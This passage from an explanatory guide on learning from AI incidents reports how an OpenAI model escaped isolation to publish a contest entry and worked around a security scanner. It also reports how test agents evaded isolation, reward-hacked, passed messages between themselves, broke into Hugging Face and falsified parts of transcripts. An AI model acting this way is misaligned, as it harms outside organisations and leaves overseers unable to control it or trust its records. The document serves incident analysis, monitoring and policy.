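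In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training recipe for a small language model, as part of a public contest, and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked entrants to submit to a public website. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then published its entry. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This did no harm, but it would have if the model had published confidential data.

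In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Each action looked acceptable by itself, and only the sequence revealed the model's goal.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the observed failures. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and it trained the new model to remember them better. The shop's Scenario D, in which the agent forgets which accounts to leave alone, depends on the same weakness. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviewed the whole sequence of actions and could pause a session until the user had looked at it, and it gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

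Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

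OpenAI chose the situations in this replay because the model had already misbehaved in them, whereas Deployment Simulation started from a random sample. The replay can show whether new safeguards would catch similar failures, but not how common such failures are or whether the model will fail in new ways. It also can't show how often the monitor interrupts legitimate work, which developers have to measure on ordinary sessions. OpenAI has kept adjusting the monitor because the first version was deliberately cautious.

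OpenAI also notes that the model will not always repeat the unwanted action, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. If the monitor raises no alert during a replay, the model may not have repeated the action. Developers should therefore judge the monitor only on replays in which the model misbehaved again. Suppose they replay 20 situations, the model misbehaves in ten and the monitor catches all ten. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the monitor could still be missing about a quarter of such actions. OpenAI did not publish its counts, so readers can't do this calculation for its replay.

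Near misses need two grades, one for what happened and one for what could have happened. In one case that OpenAI judged low-severity, a model's commands kept hanging, so it issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed out before it took effect. The low grade may be right because the command could have affected only one machine, but the timeout doesn't justify it.

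OpenAI caught these problems because few people were using the model, somebody was watching and the company could pause it. OpenAI's own account is the only evidence of how well the response worked.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published that account, its staff discovered that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

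According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's customers lost no data. OpenAI had several earlier chances to recognise the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a shared message board and the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of this |
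| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in a hacking test, which were passing messages through an internal software service | The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The overloaded service failed. Responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | They opened a security incident, took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and blocked the known weaknesses |
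| 7 July | The new protections were in place | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert revealed unusual activity by agents in a hacking test | OpenAI stopped the tests and investigated |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

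The agents regained internet access on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

Preserved evidence made the connection possible. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and it had come across the same outside account in its own investigation. Containment took longer. A developer can stop every copy of a model quickly only if it knows where they all are. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it identified another version and shut that down too.

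#### The causes OpenAI named

In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company names four kinds of behaviour that contributed:

- reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way that the test's designers did not intend
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication between agents
- agents adopting goals from one another

The impossible tasks seem especially important. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways, and some turned to outside companies' systems.

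Training had encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed the runs that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common over time. Some had earned rewards, which made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work in teams led them to cooperate without being asked.

OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the model's full ability. That was reasonable, since a developer learns little from a hacking test if a filter stops the hacking.

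The reason does not apply to monitors that only watch. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning and its actions, on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had improved its monitoring methods after studying the incident, so the monitors it had at the time might have done worse. Even so, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and an ordinary monitor would have had a good chance of noticing.

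#### The new rule on pausing

OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. The most severe alerts reach security and research staff at any hour. If the staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June the on-call staff could let the test continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, responders have to stop if they know the alert is real or are unsure. A mistaken pause usually wastes some computing time. Half an hour is also short compared with the just under 13 hours that the agents in this attack took to get from a single server to administrator access across several groups of servers.

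The rule covers only alerts from the new monitors, so it would not have applied to the June alert, which came from a conventional security tool, or to the behaviour a team noticed in May without any alert. OpenAI is therefore writing a wider protocol, which will define the behaviour and security signals that staff must escalate, the teams that must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Restart approval matters because the tests had resumed two days after responders found that an intruder controlled the service. OpenAI is also building tools that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

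#### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

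OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many agents already had the correct answers but believed that the scoring software would also check how they got them. Both accounts agree that OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved these agents' scores. The agents' motive affects the choice of fix. Hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had only wanted answers, but agents that want to understand their grading have a reason to break into any system that might contain information about it.

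The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Even so, investigators should take their evidence from records that the agents under investigation cannot change.

The researchers describe the investigation's limits. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, although these are often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the researchers say no removal affected their conclusions except where they noted it. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They say this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

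The most important limit of the researchers' review is its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal start as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the agents' behaviour during training, OpenAI's own investigation or the company's planned fixes. The researchers therefore did not examine why the warnings in May and June had so little effect, which OpenAI says it is still reviewing.

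METR has since called for AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results.

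### Checking for the same cause elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. It found three incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). A review like this is one of the easiest ways to learn from an incident, because somebody else has already suffered the harm and described what to look for.

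Searching records after the event also shows what a company missed at the time. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, because the company noticed these incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered which models, period and kinds of test the review covered, or whether these were the only incidents. Any developer reporting such a search should answer those questions. Readers also need to know how many runs there were altogether to judge how thorough a search of 141,006 runs was.

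Anthropic disclosed another failure in its August 2026 Risk Report, this time in its own access controls. It pays contractors, through outside firms, to talk to its models and judge their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not work on the platforms these contractors used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms had screening too weak to keep out even less sophisticated attackers.

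A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations could have noticed a problem. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model check every message people sent during that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

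This is good evidence that the gap did little harm, but it depends on the model having flagged the dangerous conversations. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would have helped show how many the model missed.

Anthropic learned of a separate failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off that access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

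Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought. It also corrected a risk assessment it had published in February, which had not considered the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk from its models at that time as low instead of very low. Few companies publicly correct a safety assessment, and outsiders could not have found this mistake.

A safeguard can work in testing but be missing from one of the routes by which people reach the model. Developers should list every route, including those for contractors, staff and tests, and regularly check each one by sending a harmless request that the filters should block. If an answer comes back, the filters are off. Anthropic's ordinary records could not have revealed the problem, because the setting that turned off the filters had also stopped the records.

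### Common errors

In July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the agents had used. The agents found others within about a day of the tests resuming, because the tests still contained tasks that no model had solved, the agents were still highly persistent, and the monitors were still not running. A flaw in the software explained how the agents had taken control of the service, but not why they had tried. Responders who treat an incident as an ordinary security fault may find the flaw and look no further. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

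Before restarting an activity, staff should therefore ask whether the same harm could happen through a different weakness. If it could, they have not fixed the underlying cause. OpenAI has since gone further and now trains its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely, and to distrust instructions from unverified sources.

Lessons can also fail to reach the people who need them. Staff at OpenAI had noticed the message board in late May, and responders identified it again on 27 June, yet the leaders dealing with the outage on 5 July did not know about it. The company's experience with its long-running model should have been another warning. By early July it knew that a persistent model might look for ways out of its isolated environment, and it had built a monitor for that model's work. It still resumed the hacking tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning.

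A single log of incidents and near misses, open to the security, safety and training teams, would make it less likely that lessons stay within one team. Someone must also have the job of comparing the entries, because two reports that look minor separately may describe the same problem. An outside reviewer can check whether teams share lessons by asking people in one team what another team learned from its last serious incident.

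Developers may also learn only the exact failure. After the sycophancy rollback of 2025, OpenAI promised a test for sycophancy, which would do nothing to catch a different fault in a model's personality. The Hugging Face case suggests describing a failure at several levels and testing each:

- Agents leave messages for one another in a particular part of a particular service.
- Agents use any shared service to communicate without permission.
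- Agents that cannot complete a task start to act outside it.

On 8 July, the agents could have passed a test based on the narrowest description of the problem, because they had switched to a new way of leaving messages. A test based on the broadest description might have caught the problem in early May, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task spent a long time looking for a way round its restrictions.

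Since the incident, OpenAI has built a test that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that its commercial products use reduced the rate of these attacks more than a hundredfold. The result is encouraging for ExploitGym, but OpenAI chose that test because it already knew what had gone wrong there. The company acknowledges that future incidents may look different and plans to use audits to search for kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests miss.

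## Using outside research and incident records

Anthropic would not have found that its own models had broken into other organisations if OpenAI had not disclosed a similar case. Developers can therefore learn from failures elsewhere, as well as from academic papers, bug reports and intelligence about attackers. But there is far more of this material than any safety team can study, and most of it is irrelevant to any given product.

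### Sorting what comes in

Developers can sort most outside research and incident records by asking whether each item applies to their system and which step of which threat model it changes. If an item applies but fits no existing scenario, the threat model needs a new scenario.

It is often harder to decide whether outside research or an incident record applies than to find it. In *RiskLens*, a study of how to match past failures to new products, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) suggest asking which circumstances allowed the failure, whether they exist for the new product, and what would prevent a similar outcome. They argue that an incident from another industry may hold a useful lesson, while one involving the same technology may not apply, for example because the new product has a safeguard that the old one lacked.

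Different kinds of outside evidence tend to change different parts of a threat model. Academic papers mostly show that a behaviour is possible, or how common it is under test conditions. Bug reports describe a specific way to attack a system, and some developers pay outsiders for them through bug bounties. Threat intelligence comes from security firms, government agencies and developers' own abuse investigators. It covers what attackers are trying now, so it mainly changes estimates of likelihood. Accounts of other companies' incidents can change several parts of the threat model at once.

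The invented appliance shop might log a month's items like this:

| Item | Does it apply? | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A paper finds that agents lose track of instructions during long jobs | Yes, because staff give the agent weekend jobs | Scenario D: the agent is more likely to forget which accounts to leave alone |
| A customer reports that the agent obeyed text in an attached document | Yes, on this very system | Scenario B: the shop has now confirmed a second way in |
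| A security firm warns that thieves are emailing shops' AI agents to get false refunds | Yes, because the agent issues refunds | A new scenario, with the same way in as B but money as the target |
| Another retailer's agent mixed up two customers who shared a phone number | Perhaps, depending on how the shop's agent matches accounts | The account mix-up may have a second cause |
| A paper finds gender bias in an image generator | No, because the agent makes no images | Nothing, unless the shop adds images |

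The shop should keep the rejected items and the reasons for rejecting them. If it later lets the agent make product pictures, someone can find the paper on image generators again.

A weakness in a competitor's model is a good reason for developers to test their own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that many models may share a weakness, and that attackers can reuse a jailbreak for one language model on many others. The report found no good way to tell everyone who needs to know about these weaknesses, including companies that build products on the affected model. Some findings never reach anyone, because developers' terms of service often forbid safety research and researchers risk losing their accounts. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this work.

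Companies that build on someone else's model seem to do the least of this checking while preparing a project and choosing a model, when it would be most useful. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 such developers and surveyed 86 more. Most knew about safety problems but often took inadequate precautions at these stages. The shop could avoid this mistake by looking up known incidents for each model it is considering.

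### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Threat models about biological weapons often include a novice who gets help from a chatbot. AI models do very well on written biology tests, but these don't show whether an untrained person can use the answers at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

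Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and lacked the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

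The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

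The finding is easy to overstate because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

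In a threat model, the result applies to the step where a novice has to carry out the laboratory work. It suggests that this step was still a serious obstacle in mid-2025, even with unfiltered models. It does not show how much AI helps a trained biologist. It also does not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, because the researchers supplied both.

The result may not hold for later models. The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only after the trial had begun. These models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and a model that got them right would remove an obstacle. Hong and colleagues point to newer tools built for biology that make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at working with the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model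 to examine. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Some obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. But this is a guess about the next generation of models, so a developer shouldn't lower a risk's rank because of it. A sensible entry in the threat model would give the estimate of 1.4 with its range, name the models and the kind of user, and require a review before the release of any stronger model. An entry containing only "trial found no uplift" would be out of date within months without readers being able to tell.

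### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Public databases are the easiest place to find other companies' failures. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and encourages them by publishing a ranking of the most frequent contributors. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 1,200 incidents in October 2025, drawn from 5,300 reports. Counting reports would therefore measure press coverage as much as harm.

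The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan the news. It separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it plausibly could. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, one of its entries, covers OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks. The entry classifies this as a hazard, with an AI-written explanation that losing the team could make future harm more likely. That may be true, but no AI system did anything in this event. An analyst who added up the monitor's entries would count management decisions alongside malfunctions.

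MIT's AI Incident Tracker mainly classifies incidents. It sorts them by cause (whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened) and by type of harm (seven broad domains and 24 narrower ones). These labels help a developer find every privacy failure, for example, but they can go out of date. In their July 2026 survey, Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme based on AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That scheme would now put most incidents under "other".

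None of these collections can show how likely a harm is. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that get reported

Suppose reports of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice rose from 20 to 40 in a year, while use tripled and journalists became 50% more likely to cover each case. With no change in safety, reports would have risen 4.5-fold. They only doubled, so harm per use fell by more than half (2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.44). The same rise would be alarming if use and coverage had stayed the same.

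Outsiders need the number of uses to calculate an incident rate, but they seldom have it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index in which AI developers scored 15% on average for disclosing how people use their models and with what effects. The number of incidents also depends on how one counts. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and whether to count each harm separately when one model harms many people.

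Developers have a large advantage in estimating how often failures happen because they know how many people use their products. They can use incident databases to learn what kinds of failure exist, then search their own records to estimate the rate of each. A database count should never be used directly as a likelihood in a ranking.

### Borrowing from public health

Health agencies have long had to act on incomplete counts of disease. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments used broad phases to decide which measures to take. Abraham and colleagues propose the same for AI harms, with six phases:

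1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear now and then, at a low rate for the amount of use.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate settles at a high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
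6. **Rare and mitigated:** controls work well, though some risk remains.

A type of harm can move back to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

The researchers correct the counts for reporting delays, amount of use and swings in media attention before placing a harm in a phase. They tested this method on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and the total distance driven each year. Distance driven provides a denominator for incident rates that other kinds of AI lack. The researchers compared 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database with the official record.

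The database and the state's records barely matched. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. When the researchers assigned phases to each source separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Allowing for late press reports did not improve the match much. If the database is this poor a guide to self-driving cars, which attract a lot of press coverage, it is unlikely to be a better one for chatbots.

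The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat, but incidents per million miles seemed to fall as companies drove more. Abraham and colleagues took this as a sign that growing use accounts for the number of incidents. The fall was not statistically significant, though, so the cars may not have become safer per mile.

The researchers conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the data as one input. To show how this could work, they pick out three turning points in California from the database reports: when Waymo's first incident appeared, when its rival Cruise expanded, and when Cruise stopped operating. Two of these were among the most important changes in the official record. But the researchers chose the turning points themselves, in a paper that also analyses the official record, so a fair test would need a panel that had not seen that record.

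They then tried deepfakes. No official record of deepfake use exists, so as a stand-in they counted the people who had bookmarked popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. After this adjustment, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and it stayed high for 43 months. The date held up when they varied their assumptions, but the stand-in is crude, since people can bookmark a tool without using it, or the reverse. Under their full scheme, the last period came out as "endemic and mitigated", but they relabelled it "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk in a lasting way. That seems reasonable, and it shows how much the result depends on judgement.

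The phases are probably most useful to a developer as a check on its own risk ranking. If a harm is growing faster than use across the industry, last year's likelihood estimate is too low, even if the developer has had no incident yet.

### Searching for incidents that match a product

A team using an incident database has to find the few relevant entries among thousands. Tang and colleagues built RiskLens for this, using 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection, and 10,443 AI products from a website that lists new ones. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to describe every incident and product under eight headings, such as the type of technology, the industry and the intended users. RiskLens then ranks incidents for a product by how many headings match and how similar the written descriptions are.

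For a digital wallet, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The wallet and the chatbot are in different industries, but both hold private information that a fault could expose. A search based only on similar wording instead suggested a dispute over the images used to train an Adobe product.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred RiskLens to the other method in 86.2% of 246 comparisons, and in 85.3% of 150 comparisons for products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o had also produced the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so RiskLens had in effect been trained to satisfy the model that judged it. One of the researchers checked 50 of the comparisons, with a second verifying them, and agreed with GPT-4o 86% of the time. This gives the result some support, though neither researcher was independent of the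 project. The study did not test whether the suggested incidents resembled anything that later went wrong with the products.

Twenty-one people with AI experience also used RiskLens to plan a risk assessment. They rated their plans as better afterwards, but the study had no control group, so another hour of thinking about the problem might have improved the plans as much. They reported more improvement in the range of risks they considered than in how they prioritised them. This fits the most plausible use for such a tool, finding scenarios a team has missed.

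Participants also named considerations missing from the eight headings, including vulnerable groups, local law and existing safeguards, so the researchers added 13 headings. Under revised criteria, the judge preferred the new version to the word-based search in 91.4% of comparisons. Tang and colleagues accept that a heading can only record that a safeguard exists. Someone who knows the product still has to work out whether it would have stopped a particular failure.

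### What developers must report

Legal reporting rules could give developers better information than news stories do. The main rule in the United States is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53. As enacted, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

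- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

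The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. They must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public can also report incidents through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

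The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice sets out how its signatories will do so. The version published in July 2025 gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. For what it calls high-risk systems, the Act sets separate deadlines, which Sidhu and colleagues give as two, ten and 15 days.

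The Code's five-day category shows how differently the two regimes treat computer break-ins. California's rules cover stolen weights only if somebody is hurt, and a cyberattack only if it reaches the catastrophic scale. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody reported any injuries. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

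OpenAI agrees that the law needs strengthening. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. SB 53's annual review won't settle the matter, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not of an incident.

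### What others can learn from the reports

Under SB 53, California keeps individual reports confidential and exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. Officials may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not provide for sending them to other developers.

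The reports may contain little to learn from. The state's form has to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It does not have to ask for a cause, and developers may add what they discover later but don't have to. A yearly summary of such reports might reveal that two models had evaded monitoring but not how they did it or what might have caught them, which an engineer at another company would want to know.

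Sidhu and colleagues found similar disagreement elsewhere about what reports are for. Reporters using the European Commission's template for incidents involving high-risk systems are asked early on to describe what went wrong and give a likely cause, leaving firm conclusions to a final report. Those using the OECD's framework are asked for much more detail about causes from the start, including overreliance, misuse and human error. The Commission's approach seems better for urgent reports because early accounts of the cause are often wrong, but someone then has to make sure the final report is submitted.

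Bommasani and colleagues suggested letting agencies pass anonymised findings to other developers who could benefit. Anthropic's search of its own test runs after the Hugging Face incident shows how valuable this could be. Full anonymity would be hard with so few companies at the frontier. A report could leave out the company's name and still describe the weakness, the conditions that led to it and a way to check for it.

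### The case for and against compulsory reporting

The best argument for compulsory incident reporting is that companies have too little reason to report voluntarily. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) attributes this to the fact that a company that reveals a failure bears the embarrassment and expense, while its competitors share the lesson. This would help explain why AI companies had reported so few of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' study. Compulsory reporting also helps researchers check other data. In the self-driving research, nobody could have checked the accuracy of the press-based counts if California had not required companies to report collisions and distance.

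Mengesha notes that other fields agreed on their procedures in advance. International health rules set deadlines for reporting outbreaks, and the nuclear industry has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents. Mengesha would go further and have AI developers, cloud companies and governments file plans for how they would respond to specified scenarios, which would reveal gaps between the plans before an emergency.

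Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting is cheap compared with other regulation, because a company bears a cost only when something goes wrong. Governments may pay more. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for the US system of compulsory cyberattack reports, though they think the benefits probably exceed this. They also warn that people don't always report what the law requires, since doctors and others under-report reactions to vaccines even where reporting is compulsory. Broad criteria can produce so many reports that the important ones are hard to find, so they recommend starting with narrow criteria and widening them as evidence comes in.

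A more serious objection is that the duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models more closely will have more to report. Compulsory reporting alone could therefore discourage monitoring. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory during training and testing would address this, and it seems the most useful change now under discussion. Publishing the amount of use or testing alongside the number of incidents would also help, because it would keep careful companies from looking worse than careless ones.

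On balance, the case for compulsory reporting of severe incidents is strong, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that California has set its threshold too high. The case is weaker for minor failures and most near misses, which would generate many reports and don't yet have settled definitions. US aviation handles many of these through a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Bommasani and colleagues favour a similar mix for AI, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. A voluntary system would depend on people trusting that a report won't be used against them, and AI developers have had little time to build that trust with regulators or with one another.

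## Ranking the risks

Developers learn of problems from tests, customer reports, incidents and outside research, and they have to rank them even though the evidence for each comes in a different form.

Suppose the invented appliance shop has grown, and its support agent now handles 2 million conversations a month. The shop wants to rank its four scenarios: wrong refund terms (A), theft of customer records through hidden text (B), unsafe product advice (C) and deletion of records during a long task (D). The shop's figures are also invented.

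### The severity and likelihood grid

Many organisations start with a grid, also known as a risk matrix. Staff put each risk into a band for severity and a band for likelihood, and the cell where the two bands meet gives the rating. The EU's Code of Practice accepts a grid as a way to express severe risks, as Ziosi and colleagues note, along with single scores and probability distributions. The shop's grid might look like this:

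| Cases a month | Under $1,000 a case | $1,000 to $100,000 a case | Over $100,000 a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | Medium: A | High | High |
| 1 to 100 | Low | Medium: C and D | High |
| Under 1 | Low | Low | Medium: B |

A happens about 2,000 times a month and costs a customer $20 each time. B succeeds about once in five months and costs $300,000. C happens twice a month and costs $50,000 on average. D may happen up to 60 times a month and costs $5,000 each time. All four get the same rating, so the grid doesn't help in deciding which to address first.

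The bands are too coarse. The middle cell runs from one case a month at $1,000 to 100 cases a month at $100,000 each, so two risks can differ 10,000-fold in monthly cost and get the same rating. Near the edge of a band, small differences matter too much. If an analyst put the cost of C at $101,000 instead of $99,000, its rating would jump to High.

A grid can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults of such methods and repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably belong in the top frequency band, which has no upper limit. The standard then rates the first leak Medium, because an ounce is negligible, and the second High. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds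 a week, more than five times as much as the second.

Some teams number the bands and multiply the numbers, which looks more exact. Krisper objects that band numbers show only an order, so their product has no meaning. The shop can reverse its ranking by changing the numbers, even though the evidence stays the same. If it calls the bands 1, 2 and 3, C and D score 4 and outrank A and B, which score 3. With 1, 2 and 5, A and B score 5 and outrank C and D, which still score 4.

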